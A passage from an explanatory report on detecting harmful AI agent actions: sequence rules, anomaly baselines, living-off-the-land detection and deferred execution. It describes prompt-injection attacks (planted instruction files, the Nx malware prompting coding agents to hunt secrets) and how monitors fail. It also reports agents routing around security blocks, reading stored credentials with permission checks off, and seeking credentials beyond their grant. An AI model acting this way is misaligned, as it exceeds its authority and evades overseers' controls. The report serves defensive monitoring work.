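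Of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks, the generic rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 1,012 (52.4%), raised one at that call in 342 (17.7%), and raised none in 577 (29.9%). The early alarms came a median of one tool call before the harmful call. An alarm at the harmful call is still in time if the monitor checks calls before the harness runs them, but it leaves no time for a person to investigate.

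The 52.4% figure probably overstates how often the rules recognised an attack early. The rules also flagged many harmless runs, so some early alarms were likely responses to the user's own task. The runs were recordings, so no alarm stopped an agent, and the study does not cover what an agent would do after a monitor blocked it.

### Trusting the history

An attacker can write into the history that a rule relies on, and a test of this defeated the payee rule in 94.0% of the banking runs it had flagged. The repair is to trust only answers to lookups that the agent issued. Kekatos and colleagues define a known payee as:

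*known(p) ↔ ● (lookup(t) ∧ ○ result(t, p))*

Here ● means "at the previous step" and ○ means "at the next step". A payee *p* becomes known only if the agent made a lookup *t* and the result that followed contained *p*. Text that merely looks like account data no longer counts. With this definition, the tested attack never succeeded, and the detection and false-positive rates did not change. The repair assumes that the source of the lookup is trustworthy.

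The original and repaired rules gave identical results on the unaltered recordings and differed only under the deliberate attack. An operator who tests a rule only on ordinary traces could therefore choose the weaker version without noticing.

### Twelve fields for each event

Many useful rules need information that current benchmarks don't record. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event and compare them with what AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge (a collection of labelled agent records) provide.

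| Fields | What they record | In the three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| *tool*, *action* | The tool and what it did | Present |
| *object* | What the action affected | In 34% to 47% of runs |
| *recipient* | Who received the money or data | In 6% to 58% of runs |
| *actor*, *source* | Who acted, and where the data came from | Not rated |
| *timestamp* | When the event happened | Missing |
| *approval_id* | Which approval covers the action | Missing |
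| *session_id* | Which session the event belongs to | Missing |
| *state_before*, *state_after* | The system's state on either side of the action | Missing |
| *trust_domain* | How far the origin of the data can be trusted | Missing |

The missing fields determine which rules a benchmark can test. Without timestamps, a monitor cannot apply a 24-hour limit on consent. Without approval identifiers, it cannot check that the user approved this payee and this amount. According to Kekatos and colleagues, the harness already has all twelve fields when it makes a tool call, so recording them adds little overhead. But an approval field stays empty if the user never has a chance to approve anything, so benchmark designers need to change the interaction as well as the log.

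### Sequence rules in a commercial service

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has brought sequence rules into a commercial product. Its older policy language, Cedar, evaluates each request separately. Dogwood, which AWS released in 2026, extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events and is based on part of metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026).

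An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* closely resembles the repaired payee rule. It permits a transfer only if an account lookup in the same session returned the destination account within the past hour. Another example makes each approval valid for a single transfer. Both rely on AWS's service to record requests and responses as separate events, with their inputs, outputs and session.

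Whether a rule counts requests or responses can determine whether it works. InfoQ describes a policy that caps an agent's total transfers at $5,000. Suppose the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero when each request arrives, and all three go through. If it adds up requests, the third brings the total to $6,000 and the service refuses it. The two versions differ by one word and give the same results when the agent makes one transfer at a time.

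Checking a rule against history may take longer as the event log grows, and rules with conditions on history cannot use the automated analysis that AWS offers for Cedar policies. AWS's *Temporal policies* limits the time window to 24 hours and the history to one session, so a rule in this service cannot connect a script written on Monday with its execution on Friday. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a determined caller, because the caller chooses the session identifier. The service has a log-only mode, which lets operators see what a new rule would block before they enforce it.

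### Following data through files

The rules so far concern tool calls with named arguments, such as a payee. A shell command is harder to judge, because its text may not reveal its effects. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, address this by observing what a command does before letting its effects become permanent. For each command, Tether:

1. runs it in a temporary layer over the file system, so that its changes do not reach the real files
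2. records its system calls and holds its outgoing network requests
3. translates these into a small set of actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload"
4. checks the actions against the policy
5. applies the changes and releases the requests, or discards them all

Tether's memory consists of labels on files and other resources. Suppose a company's inventory is labeled "sensitive" and a status report is labeled "public". The agent uploads the report, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but changes the report's label to "sensitive". When the agent repeats the same upload command, Tether blocks it. The label follows the data through any number of copies, whereas a rule over past events, as in Dogwood, can trace only a fixed number of steps.

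The agent's own working memory has a label too. If *T* is that label and *σ(r)* is the label of a file *r*, the basic updates are:

- reading *r*: *T* becomes *T ⊔ σ(r)*
- writing to *r*: *σ(r)* becomes *σ(r) ⊔ T*

The operator ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either, so combining "public" and "sensitive" gives "sensitive". An agent that reads a sensitive file passes the "sensitive" label on to whatever it writes afterwards. Copying a file directly changes only the copy's label, because the contents do not enter the agent's memory. This avoids restricting an agent that has moved a sensitive file without reading it.

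System calls do not reveal exactly how a program uses data, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. If an agent searches every file on the machine, Tether may therefore mark it as having read secrets, even if the search returned nothing from them. This approach reduces the risk of missing a leak but causes some false alarms.

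Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved, for example, that if the agent starts with no secret data in its memory, no sequence of actions their policy allows can put any there. The proof covers actions after they have been translated from system calls. They tested the translation but did not prove it correct, so an error in it could still let a forbidden action through.

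### Harm that only the content reveals

Some harmful runs break no rule about files, payees or approvals. Sistla and colleagues estimate that no formal monitor can judge 28.2% of trajectories in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena, two benchmarks of agents doing technical work, because judging them requires reading the content. Their wording suggests that these percentages cover only the trajectories that Tether could replay but not fully model, so the figures for the whole benchmarks may differ.

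Kekatos and colleagues found a similar limit. In about 29% of the STAC attacks, the harm was in what a text meant. On R-Judge, where many of the unsafe cases involve misinformation, bad advice or privacy leaks, their generic rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones, so an alarm was weak evidence that a record was unsafe.

Malicious and legitimate edits can look the same even in more detailed system logs. A rule can at most select such an edit for a model judge to read.

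## Learning what normal behaviour looks like

In anomaly detection, the monitor records how a system behaves when nothing is wrong and raises an alarm when later behaviour departs from that baseline. Unlike a rule, this method needs no description of the harmful pattern, so it can in principle catch a new attack. But it also flags harmless behaviour that is missing from the baseline.

Most early systems profiled users, but Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues profiled programs in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They slid a short window along a program's system calls and built a database of which calls followed which within it. They mainly tested sendmail, a program that delivers email, by sending it 112 varied messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the database needed only about 1,500 entries, and in a shorter run almost no new patterns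 appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other programs differed clearly from sendmail, with mismatches in about 5% to 32% of comparisons. Four successful attacks, three on sendmail and one on a printing program, produced mismatches in 0.3% to 4.2% of comparisons.

Forrest and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold. Choosing one would have been hard, because an accidental loop in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other produced 1.8% mismatches, a higher rate than two of the four attacks did. They could not give a false-positive rate because they added every mismatch from a normal message to the database and had not yet tried the method on a busy mail server.

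### Windows of tool calls

The same idea works with tool calls in place of system calls. Later versions of the method stored each window whole, which is easier to follow. Suppose a coding agent has completed two normal runs:

- Run 1: read, edit, test, edit, test, commit
- Run 2: search, read, edit, test, commit

With windows of length three, the first run has four windows and the second has three. Two windows occur in both runs, so the baseline holds five:

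- read, edit, test
- edit, test, edit
- test, edit, test
- edit, test, commit
- search, read, edit

The score of a new run is the share of its windows that are missing from the baseline.

| New run | Unseen windows | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| search, read, upload, edit, test, commit | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| read, read, edit, test, commit | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| search, read, edit, test, commit | 0 of 3 | 0% |

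The upload stands out. The second run scores 33% only because the agent read two files in a row, and a threshold below that would cause a false alarm. The third run scores zero even if the edit plants a backdoor, because the windows contain only tool names, not what the agent wrote. Recording more normal runs would clear the second run, but it would also widen what counts as normal. If every possible window had occurred in some normal run, the monitor could never raise an alarm.

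### A profile of the workflow

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, reduce false alarms from harmless changes of order by learning which tools depend on which. Their input is the tool calls, with arguments and results, that a gateway between the agent and its tools has logged. One of their two test agents directs patients to hospital departments. TraceAegis builds its profile in three steps:

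1. It assigns each tool a level, based on the order of calls in past runs. For the clinic agent, listing symptom keywords is level 1, recommending departments is level 2, and fetching a department's checklist is level 3. Tools on the same level may run in any order.
2. It splits each run into units. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety produces one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
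3. A language model writes a rule for each type of unit by merging the conditions from past runs, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

TraceAegis gives a new run a verdict rather than a numerical score. It first checks whether each unit has occurred before, then uses a language model to check whether the conditions match the rule. A run that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry passes the first check and should fail the second.

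The second agent files purchase requests. Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each agent, and compared TraceAegis with the same language models judging the traces without a profile. They don't report false-positive rates, but their other figures imply the rates below for a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces.

| Agent and model | Detection rate, model alone | Detection rate, TraceAegis | False-positive rate, model alone | False-positive rate, TraceAegis |
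|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% | 97.0% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 96.3% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49.0% | 93.3% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

With the two best models, the profile improved detection in all four cases but raised more false alarms in three of them. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the implied false-positive rate on the clinic agent was about 36%. Without the levels, accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B fell from 94.7% to 42.0%, which is worse than random guessing.

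In a test at a technology company, TraceAegis flagged 132 (94.3%) of 140 sequences that an internal red team had manipulated, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it raised in that test. All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, which is the easiest kind of behaviour to build a baseline for.

### A compressed summary of the run

A recurrent autoencoder is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time, compresses it into a short summary and then tries to rebuild the sequence from that summary. If it has trained only on normal runs, it should rebuild normal runs well and others badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as an anomaly score. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, adds a comparison between the summary and the user's task, to catch a run that is orderly but does the wrong job. The input is the task and the list of steps, each converted into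 numbers that represent its meaning. Training minimises

*L = L*(contrastive) *+ 0.5 · L*(reconstruction)

The first term is small when a run's summary is closer to its own task than other runs' summaries are. The second is the rebuilding error. The F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.92 with both terms, 0.82 with only the first and 0.75 with only the second.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal runs from two public collections. The main test set had 1,000 normal runs and 836 runs into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three steps that did not belong. Trajectory Guard detected 91% of the altered runs with a precision of 94%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 5%. Many of the inserted steps look more like mistakes than attacks. For example, one step closes the music app in the middle of a request for song charts.

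In further tests by Advani, the network flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 logs of failures in multi-agent systems. Neither set contained harmless runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Trajectory Guard takes about 32 milliseconds to check a run, at least 17 times faster than the language models Advani compared it with. But it summarises every run in 128 numbers, regardless of length. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more, with more false alarms on long runs. A coding agent's run can be far longer than 11 steps.

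### A language model trained mostly on attacks

In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) fine-tuned an existing security model with 8 billion parameters, training it further on 80,851 specialised examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces in the OpenTelemetry format. Because the model learns from examples of attacks, this is not anomaly detection in the strict sense. Del Rosario estimates that about 90% of the training data concerned attacks.

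The model reads a trace of timestamps, agents, tool calls and their outcomes, and labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. On 15 malicious and 15 harmless traces, it labelled nine of the malicious ones (60%) and ten of the harmless ones (66.7%) as malicious. It labelled the other 11 suspicious. If "suspicious" counts as an alarm, it flagged all 30 traces, so its alarms didn't help an analyst tell malicious traces from harmless ones. Thirty traces are too few for precise rates, but enough to show a serious problem.

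The model flagged routine, harmless workflows. It interpreted a report that an agent had generated and emailed as data theft, and a check of disk usage as attempted resource exhaustion. Del Rosario then told the model that most business workflows are benign and gave it worked examples, but the results did not change. The same model had answered 74% of the questions correctly in a multiple-choice security test, so its errors came from too little exposure to normal work rather than a lack of knowledge about attacks.

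### Why agents are hard to profile

Forrest and colleagues relied on a program's code being mostly static, with system calls at fixed places. An agent has no fixed code of this kind, because a model chooses each action during the run. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested four models on 200 questions, for 8,000 runs in total, and found between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs of the same question. In a smaller test on programming tasks, average run length differed about eightfold between models. CPU and memory use also vary between runs.

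*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a pattern in which two runs of the same task make the same tool calls in the same order but with different arguments. A monitor that profiled only the order of tools would have a steadier baseline, but it could miss a harmful run that uses the ordinary tools in the ordinary order. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful run a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A detector that had the tool names, the length of the results and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments reached only 0.64. With the meaning of the arguments and results, the same kind of detector reached 0.92, and a simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975. The meaning of the arguments and results was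 therefore much better evidence of harm than the steadier features, even though it varies between harmless runs.

The detector without content had seemed much better, scoring 0.90, when training and test runs shared the same tasks. Zavrak attributes the difference to the detector memorising which tools go with which task instead of learning what an attack looks like.

### When the baseline goes out of date

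Giving an agent a new skill or switching it to a new model can make its normal work look strange. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect of new tools by hiding tool names from detectors that had already been trained. When every tool was unfamiliar, the false-positive rate of a network that reads the sequence of tools rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. With about half the tools hidden, the network had already lost its advantage over simpler detectors. This was partly because its training had included no unknown tools. When the researchers hid a random fifth of the tool names during training, the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, although the detector still became worse at ranking harmful runs above harmless ones.

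Performance fell further when the environment changed. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on one benchmark and tested them on AgentDojo, where none did better than chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52). Detectors of the same types trained on AgentDojo itself scored 0.74 to 0.996. The best of them had an easy task, because five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in no harmless run. A near-perfect score on one benchmark may therefore reflect the wording of its attacks. Liu and colleagues tested their detectors on data they had built themselves, as did Del Rosario, so the same caution applies to their results.

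A new model can also change the false-positive rate while the tools stay the same. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector for tampering with an agent's stored memory on 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The detector flagged 41.2% of the sessions. Its alarms depended entirely on whether the agent had looked something up in its memory before sending a message, and models differed in how often they did this. A 14th model never did so in 200 sessions and triggered no alarms.

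### Choosing which runs to compare

A baseline works best when the runs behind it resemble one another. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tested this and reported the results in the abstract of a talk at its own conference. Across 656 runs of three Claude models, it built a baseline of clean runs from the number, order and variety of tool calls. Every alarm was correct on well-defined tasks, but on vague tasks the signal "falls apart", and about 30% of misaligned runs looked completely normal until the researchers compared the agents' outputs. The abstract gives no detection rate, so the method may have missed many misaligned runs even on well-defined tasks. Still, the result fits the evidence from TraceAegis, whose agents had well-defined jobs.

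An operator can build a separate baseline for each agent, each type of task or each organisation. None of these studies compares the three kinds of baseline directly, but they indicate where each is likely to fail.

A separate baseline for each agent accounts for the habits of its model and harness, which can differ greatly between agents. In SyFI TraceLab, a collection of traces from developers' real work, 15.3% of Claude's shell commands ran a single program, compared with 71.2% of Codex's. Running several programs in one command would therefore be routine for Claude and less usual for Codex. But a general-purpose agent does so many kinds of work that its own baseline may still be very broad, and a model update can immediately make that baseline obsolete.

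A baseline for each task type is narrower, and Bühler and colleagues found that repeated runs of a task are similar, which supports using one. But the monitor must first identify the agent's task, and a new or rare task has little or no history to compare with.

Pooling traces from all the agents in an organisation provides the most data and can cover tasks that are new to one agent but familiar to another. It also produces the broadest definition of normal, so an upload that is unusual for the payroll team could be missed because similar uploads are routine for the publishing team. Borrowing a baseline from another organisation looks even worse, because the trained detectors transferred so badly between benchmarks. Forrest and colleagues saw a security advantage in local baselines, since an attack missed at one site may be detected at another.

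Any baseline needs clean runs, and new ones after every major change. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) collected normal behaviour both by exercising each program deliberately and by tracing its live use. Deliberate exercises are clean but may omit much of what agents do in practice, while the more realistic traces from live use may already contain the harm. For example, a baseline learned at OpenAI in June could have included as normal the notes that agents were leaving for one another before the July incident.

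## Detecting living-off-the-land techniques

An intruder who uses only the tools already on a machine brings no malicious file for a scanner to find. Such intrusions are now common, and according to The Hacker News (2026), 82% of the security company CrowdStrike's detections in 2025 involved no malware. Defenders therefore learned to look for suspicious circumstances in how a tool is run, but coding agents now create many of the same circumstances during ordinary work.

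### Judging a tool by its context

There is rarely a single sign of a living-off-the-land technique, according to CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024). Defenders combine several weak signs instead:

- The parent process is the program that started the tool. A command that prints the current user's name means little by itself, but it is suspicious if Word or Excel started it.
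- The command line is the tool's name together with its options. If a company always runs a tool with the same options, a new one stands out.
- The account shows whose privileges the tool is using. Office workers without technical duties hardly ever open a command prompt to look up network settings, but an intruder using their account might.
- The combination of these may be rare even when each part is common.

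The detection system *ProblemChild* (2020) scores each pair of parent and child processes. The score combines a suspicion rating, from a model trained on harmful and harmless events, with how common the pair is on the local network. The system then joins the pairs into chains and ranks them so that analysts can start with the rarest. A pair that is absent from the model's training data ranks lower if it occurs every day on that network.

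*Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021) describes a classifier trained on process records from Microsoft's security software. In active learning, the system selects the examples it would learn most from, and a human analyst labels them. The classifier reads one command and its parent process at a time, because storing and analysing sequences would have taken more resources. Like the memoryless filter in the first section, it therefore cannot connect a command with an attempt that failed a minute earlier.

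To connect such events, analysts often sort them by the attacker's likely aim. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public list of attackers' tactics, including credential access (stealing logins), execution (running code) and persistence (keeping access). CISA recommends putting the ATT&CK phase in each alert's name so that responders can sort alerts faster.

CISA gives the example of a Windows tool that can copy the database of a company's accounts and hashed passwords. Administrators sometimes do this for legitimate reasons, so the command alone is weak evidence of theft. The file log can show that someone opened the copy, and the privilege log can show that the command used special rights. Login records identify the account, and network records may show data leaving the machine at about the same time. An administrator's backup would leave some of these signs, but a theft would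 probably leave more.

These methods work best when people and programs behave consistently. CISA advises that automated tools should have predictable limits on when they run, which machines they contact and which accounts they affect, as a nightly backup does. Agents are less predictable, as the previous section showed, and they often work under their user's own account. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 68% of respondents said they couldn't accurately distinguish agent activity from human activity, according to ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’*. The 2024 guide doesn't cover this problem. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and several partners released separate guidance on adopting AI agents.

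### A week of alarms from coding agents

In *When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July 2026, the security company Sophos measured how often coding agents trigger existing rules for detecting intruders. It examined seven days of June records from Windows machines, looking at rule hits caused by processes that agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex had started. Some of Sophos' rules block an action, while "silent" rules only record it.

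| Type of activity | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Credential access | 56.2% | At most 10% |
| Execution | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evading detection | At most 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Contact with an outside controller | At most 4.1% | 34.0% |

Sophos counted machines rather than events, so one agent repeating a command hundreds of times could not distort the figures. The silent hits came from agents making network calls, starting other processes and writing commands in ways that attackers also use. Another 4.1% of the blocking hits came from a defence that activates when it detects signs of an active attack. In every one of these cases Sophos examined, the agent was trying to run a program with a low reputation score, which means Sophos had little evidence that the program was safe. None of the programs appeared malicious.

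The most frequently triggered credential rule made up 42.6% of credential hits. It blocks programs that use a built-in Windows function to decrypt logins and other secrets saved in a browser. Sophos also found agents triggering a rule more than five years old, written to catch attackers who disguise their commands with strange formatting. Agents had begun to write commands in a similar style with no apparent need to disguise them, and Sophos has since adjusted the rule.

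These percentages show how the hits divide among tactics. They are not false-positive rates, which also require the number of harmless runs that raised no alarm. If agents had triggered blocking rules on 500 machines, that would be half of the machines running agents if there were 1,000, but only 0.5% if there were 100,000. Sophos reports neither how many machines had hits nor how many were running agents. It also does not classify every hit as harmful or harmless, so precision cannot be calculated from its figures either.

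Data from Intezer (2026), a company that triages security alerts, come closer to a measure of precision. The company reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many organisations, about 73,000 (0.43%) of which involved AI tools and agents. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) gives the breakdown: 94.1% were noise, 5.8% were security risks and 0.02% were real attacks. A "risk" is an exposure without a break-in, such as a coding agent running with its permission checks switched off.

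Precision was 0.02% if only real attacks count as correct alarms (about 15 of the 73,000 alerts), and nearly 6% if the risks count too. The alerts came from many kinds of rule, so these figures do not measure living-off-the-land detection alone. The workload is also growing, with nearly eight times as many AI-related alerts in June 2026 as in February.

### A blocked download

In one of Sophos's cases, an agent behaved like an intruder while doing something harmless. Codex was trying to download and run a Python installer from the official website. It first used certutil, a Windows tool for managing security certificates that can also download files. Attackers often use certutil to download files, and Sophos blocked the attempt.

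| Time | What the agent tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47:35 | Download the installer with certutil | Blocked |
| 06:47:36 | The same download, saved to a different location | Blocked |
| 06:57:44 | Several more variations with certutil | Blocked |
| 06:57:47 | The same download with bitsadmin, a tool for background file transfers | Blocked by a different rule |

Before agents, switching tools after a failed step was good evidence of a human intruder. When a step fails, an ordinary script stops or retries it unless its author provided an alternative. A person can think of an alternative, but so can an agent, just as it can recover from a missing program or a mistyped file name. Switching tools still suggests that something is adapting to the failure, but it no longer suggests that a person is involved.

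A monitor can still record that the agent kept going after a refusal. In the notation of the earlier section on rules, with ¬ for "not", a suitable sequence rule is:

*□ ∀u. (download(u) → ¬ ● ◆ blocked(u))*

A rule could forbid the agent from trying to download from an address after security software has blocked a download from that address. On Codex's run, the rule would raise an alarm at the second attempt, one second after the first, and it would still apply when the agent changed tools. A list of forbidden tools would need a separate entry for each tool.

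The rule needs a record of the address and the reason for the failure. If the monitor recorded a lost connection as a block, every ordinary retry would cause a false alarm. The rule also needs an exception for downloads that the user approves after the first refusal. Even then, an alarm would show only that the agent had continued past a control, not that anyone meant harm.

### What still separates the cases

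Sophos describes three other cases in enough detail to test what a monitor could use:

- Claude Code was using GStack, a popular set of skills for coding agents. GStack's browser automation ran PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to decrypt data saved in the browser.
- Claude Code, running with its permission checks switched off, closed the user's browser and ran a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials. It also listed the logins that Windows had saved.
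- Cursor tried to place a script in the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup, and Sophos blocked it. The file's name suggested an application called EZConvert.

Knowing the user's request would help interpret all four cases. A request to install Python would explain Codex's download, one to test a website could explain why Claude Code needed a browser session, and one to make EZConvert open at startup would explain Cursor's script. It is harder to think of a routine coding task that requires a list of every login saved in Windows. But Sophos's published records contain only processes and commands, not requests. Its analysts judged from the context that the GStack case was almost certainly benign, but they couldn't establish the purpose of Cursor's script without seeing its contents.

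A request can also be misleading if the agent is following an instruction from somewhere else. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (October 2026) described a file found on a computer belonging to a customer of Forever Security. The file had the name that Codex uses for a project's standing instructions, and it contained instructions to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attempt. When the firm's researchers later gave Codex an unrelated task in a folder with such a file, it followed the planted instructions in more than 90% of tests. Most of the tests used a harmless substitute for the package.

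Coding agents install packages as routinely as they download Python. The planted-file case differed because neither the user nor the project's developers had written the instruction to install the package. To detect this, a monitor has to trace the package's name back to the file where the agent first read it, then find out how that file got there. It can't distrust every instruction in such files, because developers write them for agents to follow. Sophos doesn't report where the instructions came from in any of its four cases, so a planted instruction remains possible even where the action looks routine.

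The destination helps in judging Codex's download. All the attempts were for the same file from Python's official website, and an unknown server would have been much more worrying. In the credential cases, it would help to know whether the decrypted data left the machine, but Sophos does not report any transfer. Even a transfer to a familiar destination can be unsafe. In a laboratory test described in Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026), stolen data went to the agent's own model provider, so the traffic looked normal.

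Sensitivity separates the cases differently because it reflects how much damage an action could do, whatever its purpose. Python's installer is public, so a needless alarm about it wastes only time. Browser credentials can give access to a person's email, bank and employer. If a script prints them, they also reach the model provider and possibly the company's logs. A page the agent reads later could also contain planted instructions to send the credentials elsewhere. An alarm is therefore right in both credential cases, even if the agent was only trying to automate a browser. Sophos likewise considers the action in the GStack case harmless but the rule right to block it.

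The alarm about Cursor is also justified, because a startup entry is a form of persistence and Sophos could not tell what this one would do.

An agent's behavior after a refusal is most informative when the monitor compares the scope of its attempts. Codex changed tools but kept trying to fetch the same public file. In the incident from Anthropic's log described earlier, an agent that hit an authentication error began searching for other credentials to gain access it had not been given. A monitor could treat repeated attempts at the same harmless target as a low-priority alarm and raise the priority if the agent sought new credentials, accounts or machines. Codex should still have stopped or asked the user, since the block may have been company policy.

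### The agent as the trusted tool

In the cases so far, an agent used a system tool, but an attacker can also use an installed agent as the trusted tool. On August 26, 2025, news broke that someone had published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used set of packages for building software. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, when developers installed them, the malware collected login tokens directly and checked for three command-line agents (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q). If it found one, it prompted the agent to search the machine for files likely to contain secrets. Paul McCarty, a security researcher interviewed in Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), calls this an evolution of living off the land.

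The attack as a whole did serious damage. More than 1,700 users had secrets leaked publicly, and attackers used stolen tokens to expose over 6,700 private code repositories. But the agents contributed little to this, according to Wiz's sample of victims:

- About half of the victims had at least one of the agents installed.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests.
- Almost a quarter of the requests to Gemini failed because its default settings confined it to a workspace folder.
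- In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files.

The agents' searches led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. Among the 20,000 files taken this way, Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets. The incident leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets overall, so most of the harm came from ordinary malicious code. But these figures come from one early attack that used 2025 models, and a more capable agent might find more.

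The Nx attack shows a weakness in checking an agent's actions against its instructions. The malware wrote the prompt, so an agent that searched for secret files was following its instructions, and a monitor that assumed the prompt came from the user would have found nothing wrong. The prompt's origin was better evidence, and a monitor can trace it through the parent process. Developers usually start a coding agent from a terminal or an editor, but here an installation script started it with its permission checks switched off, and the agent then searched well beyond the project. This combination could justify an alarm before the agent opened any file. However, some companies start agents from scripts in their automated build systems, so they would need to record which scripts are allowed to.

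The tactic later appeared again in a compromised version of Trivy, a code editor extension that scans software for vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2026-28353* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes malicious code designed to make the local coding agent collect sensitive information and send it out. GitHub gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The entry doesn't state how many people installed the extension or whether the agents complied.

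### Exempting the agent or restricting it

A company that gets too many alarms from coding agents can exempt the agents from some detection rules, or keep the rules and restrict what the agents may do. Sophos recommends each approach for different rules, and The Hacker News describes how to apply them.

An exemption can depend on the agent's process, the folder it works in or the reputation of the site it downloads from. The simplest exemption ignores everything a known agent starts. It would have removed the alarms about Codex's download, but also those about browser credentials. It could also have hidden much of what the agents did in the Nx attack, because the victims had installed the agents themselves. Elastic, another security company, describes a Claude Code session on a developer's Mac that made a local service reachable from outside through a tunnel. The steps appeared in the records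 as ordinary process, file and network events, all with the coding agent as their parent, so an exemption based on the parent process alone would have suppressed them all.

Defenders have made this mistake with human administrators. CISA's red teams often find that organizations have made overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a tool for running commands on other machines, because administrators use it regularly. Intruders use the same exceptions to move through the network unnoticed. CISA advises limiting each exception and raising an alarm when someone uses the tool outside it.

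A narrower exemption for Codex might cover only downloads from Python's official site into a project folder. It takes more work to maintain, since someone has to add each new site and review the old ones. Reputation scores help less with programs than with websites because a newly compiled program has no reputation yet, which makes it hard to distinguish an agent's own work from an unknown program an attacker supplied.

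Restricting the agent keeps the protection but interrupts legitimate work. If GStack cannot decrypt browser data, it may be unable to test a site that requires a login. A company can give the agent a separate browser profile with a test account, but someone has to set it up. Blocking one method may also lead the agent to try another, as Codex did, and each attempt can trigger another alarm. The restriction works better if the error message tells the agent that policy forbids the action and gives a permitted alternative.

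The Hacker News also recommends disabling the mode in which Claude Code skips its permission checks, which administrators can do centrally. This would have restored a check before the agent read stored credentials, but the additional requests would also increase approval fatigue. In the Nx attack, Gemini's default confinement to its workspace stopped almost a quarter of the requests it received, which is some evidence for limits that do not depend on the user's attention.

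Sophos's figures suggest that exemptions alone cannot solve the problem. If a company exempted agents from all the execution rules but no others, it would remove at most about 29% of the blocking hits. Most of the remaining hits would come from credential-access rules, which Sophos and The Hacker News advise keeping. To reduce those hits safely, the company has to make sure agents don't need stored credentials.

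Security vendors now sell products that both restrict agents and record their activity more fully. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian lets administrators approve named agents and blocks all others, according to SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents*. An attacker can still misuse an approved agent. SentinelOne's product links the user's request, the agent, the tool and the resulting process in one record, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents* (2026). That record would supply much of the evidence missing from Sophos's cases. Neither announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

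## Detecting actions prepared now and run later

A process is easiest to link to a user's request when it starts immediately. With deferred execution, the session may have ended by the time the harm occurs, and the harmful process may have no visible connection to the agent.

Deferred execution takes four main forms:

- Assembled script: the agent writes a program in several steps and runs it afterwards.
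- Scheduled job: the agent arranges for the operating system or the harness to run something at a set time.
- Standing instruction: the agent leaves text in a file or in its long-term memory, and a later session acts on it.
- Self-triggering loop: each run of an action sets up the next one.

All four have everyday uses. OpenClaw's "heartbeat", for example, wakes its agent every 30 minutes by default to read a checklist of standing tasks, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). If nothing needs attention, OpenClaw discards the agent's reply, so the user gets no sign that the agent ran.

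### A script built in pieces

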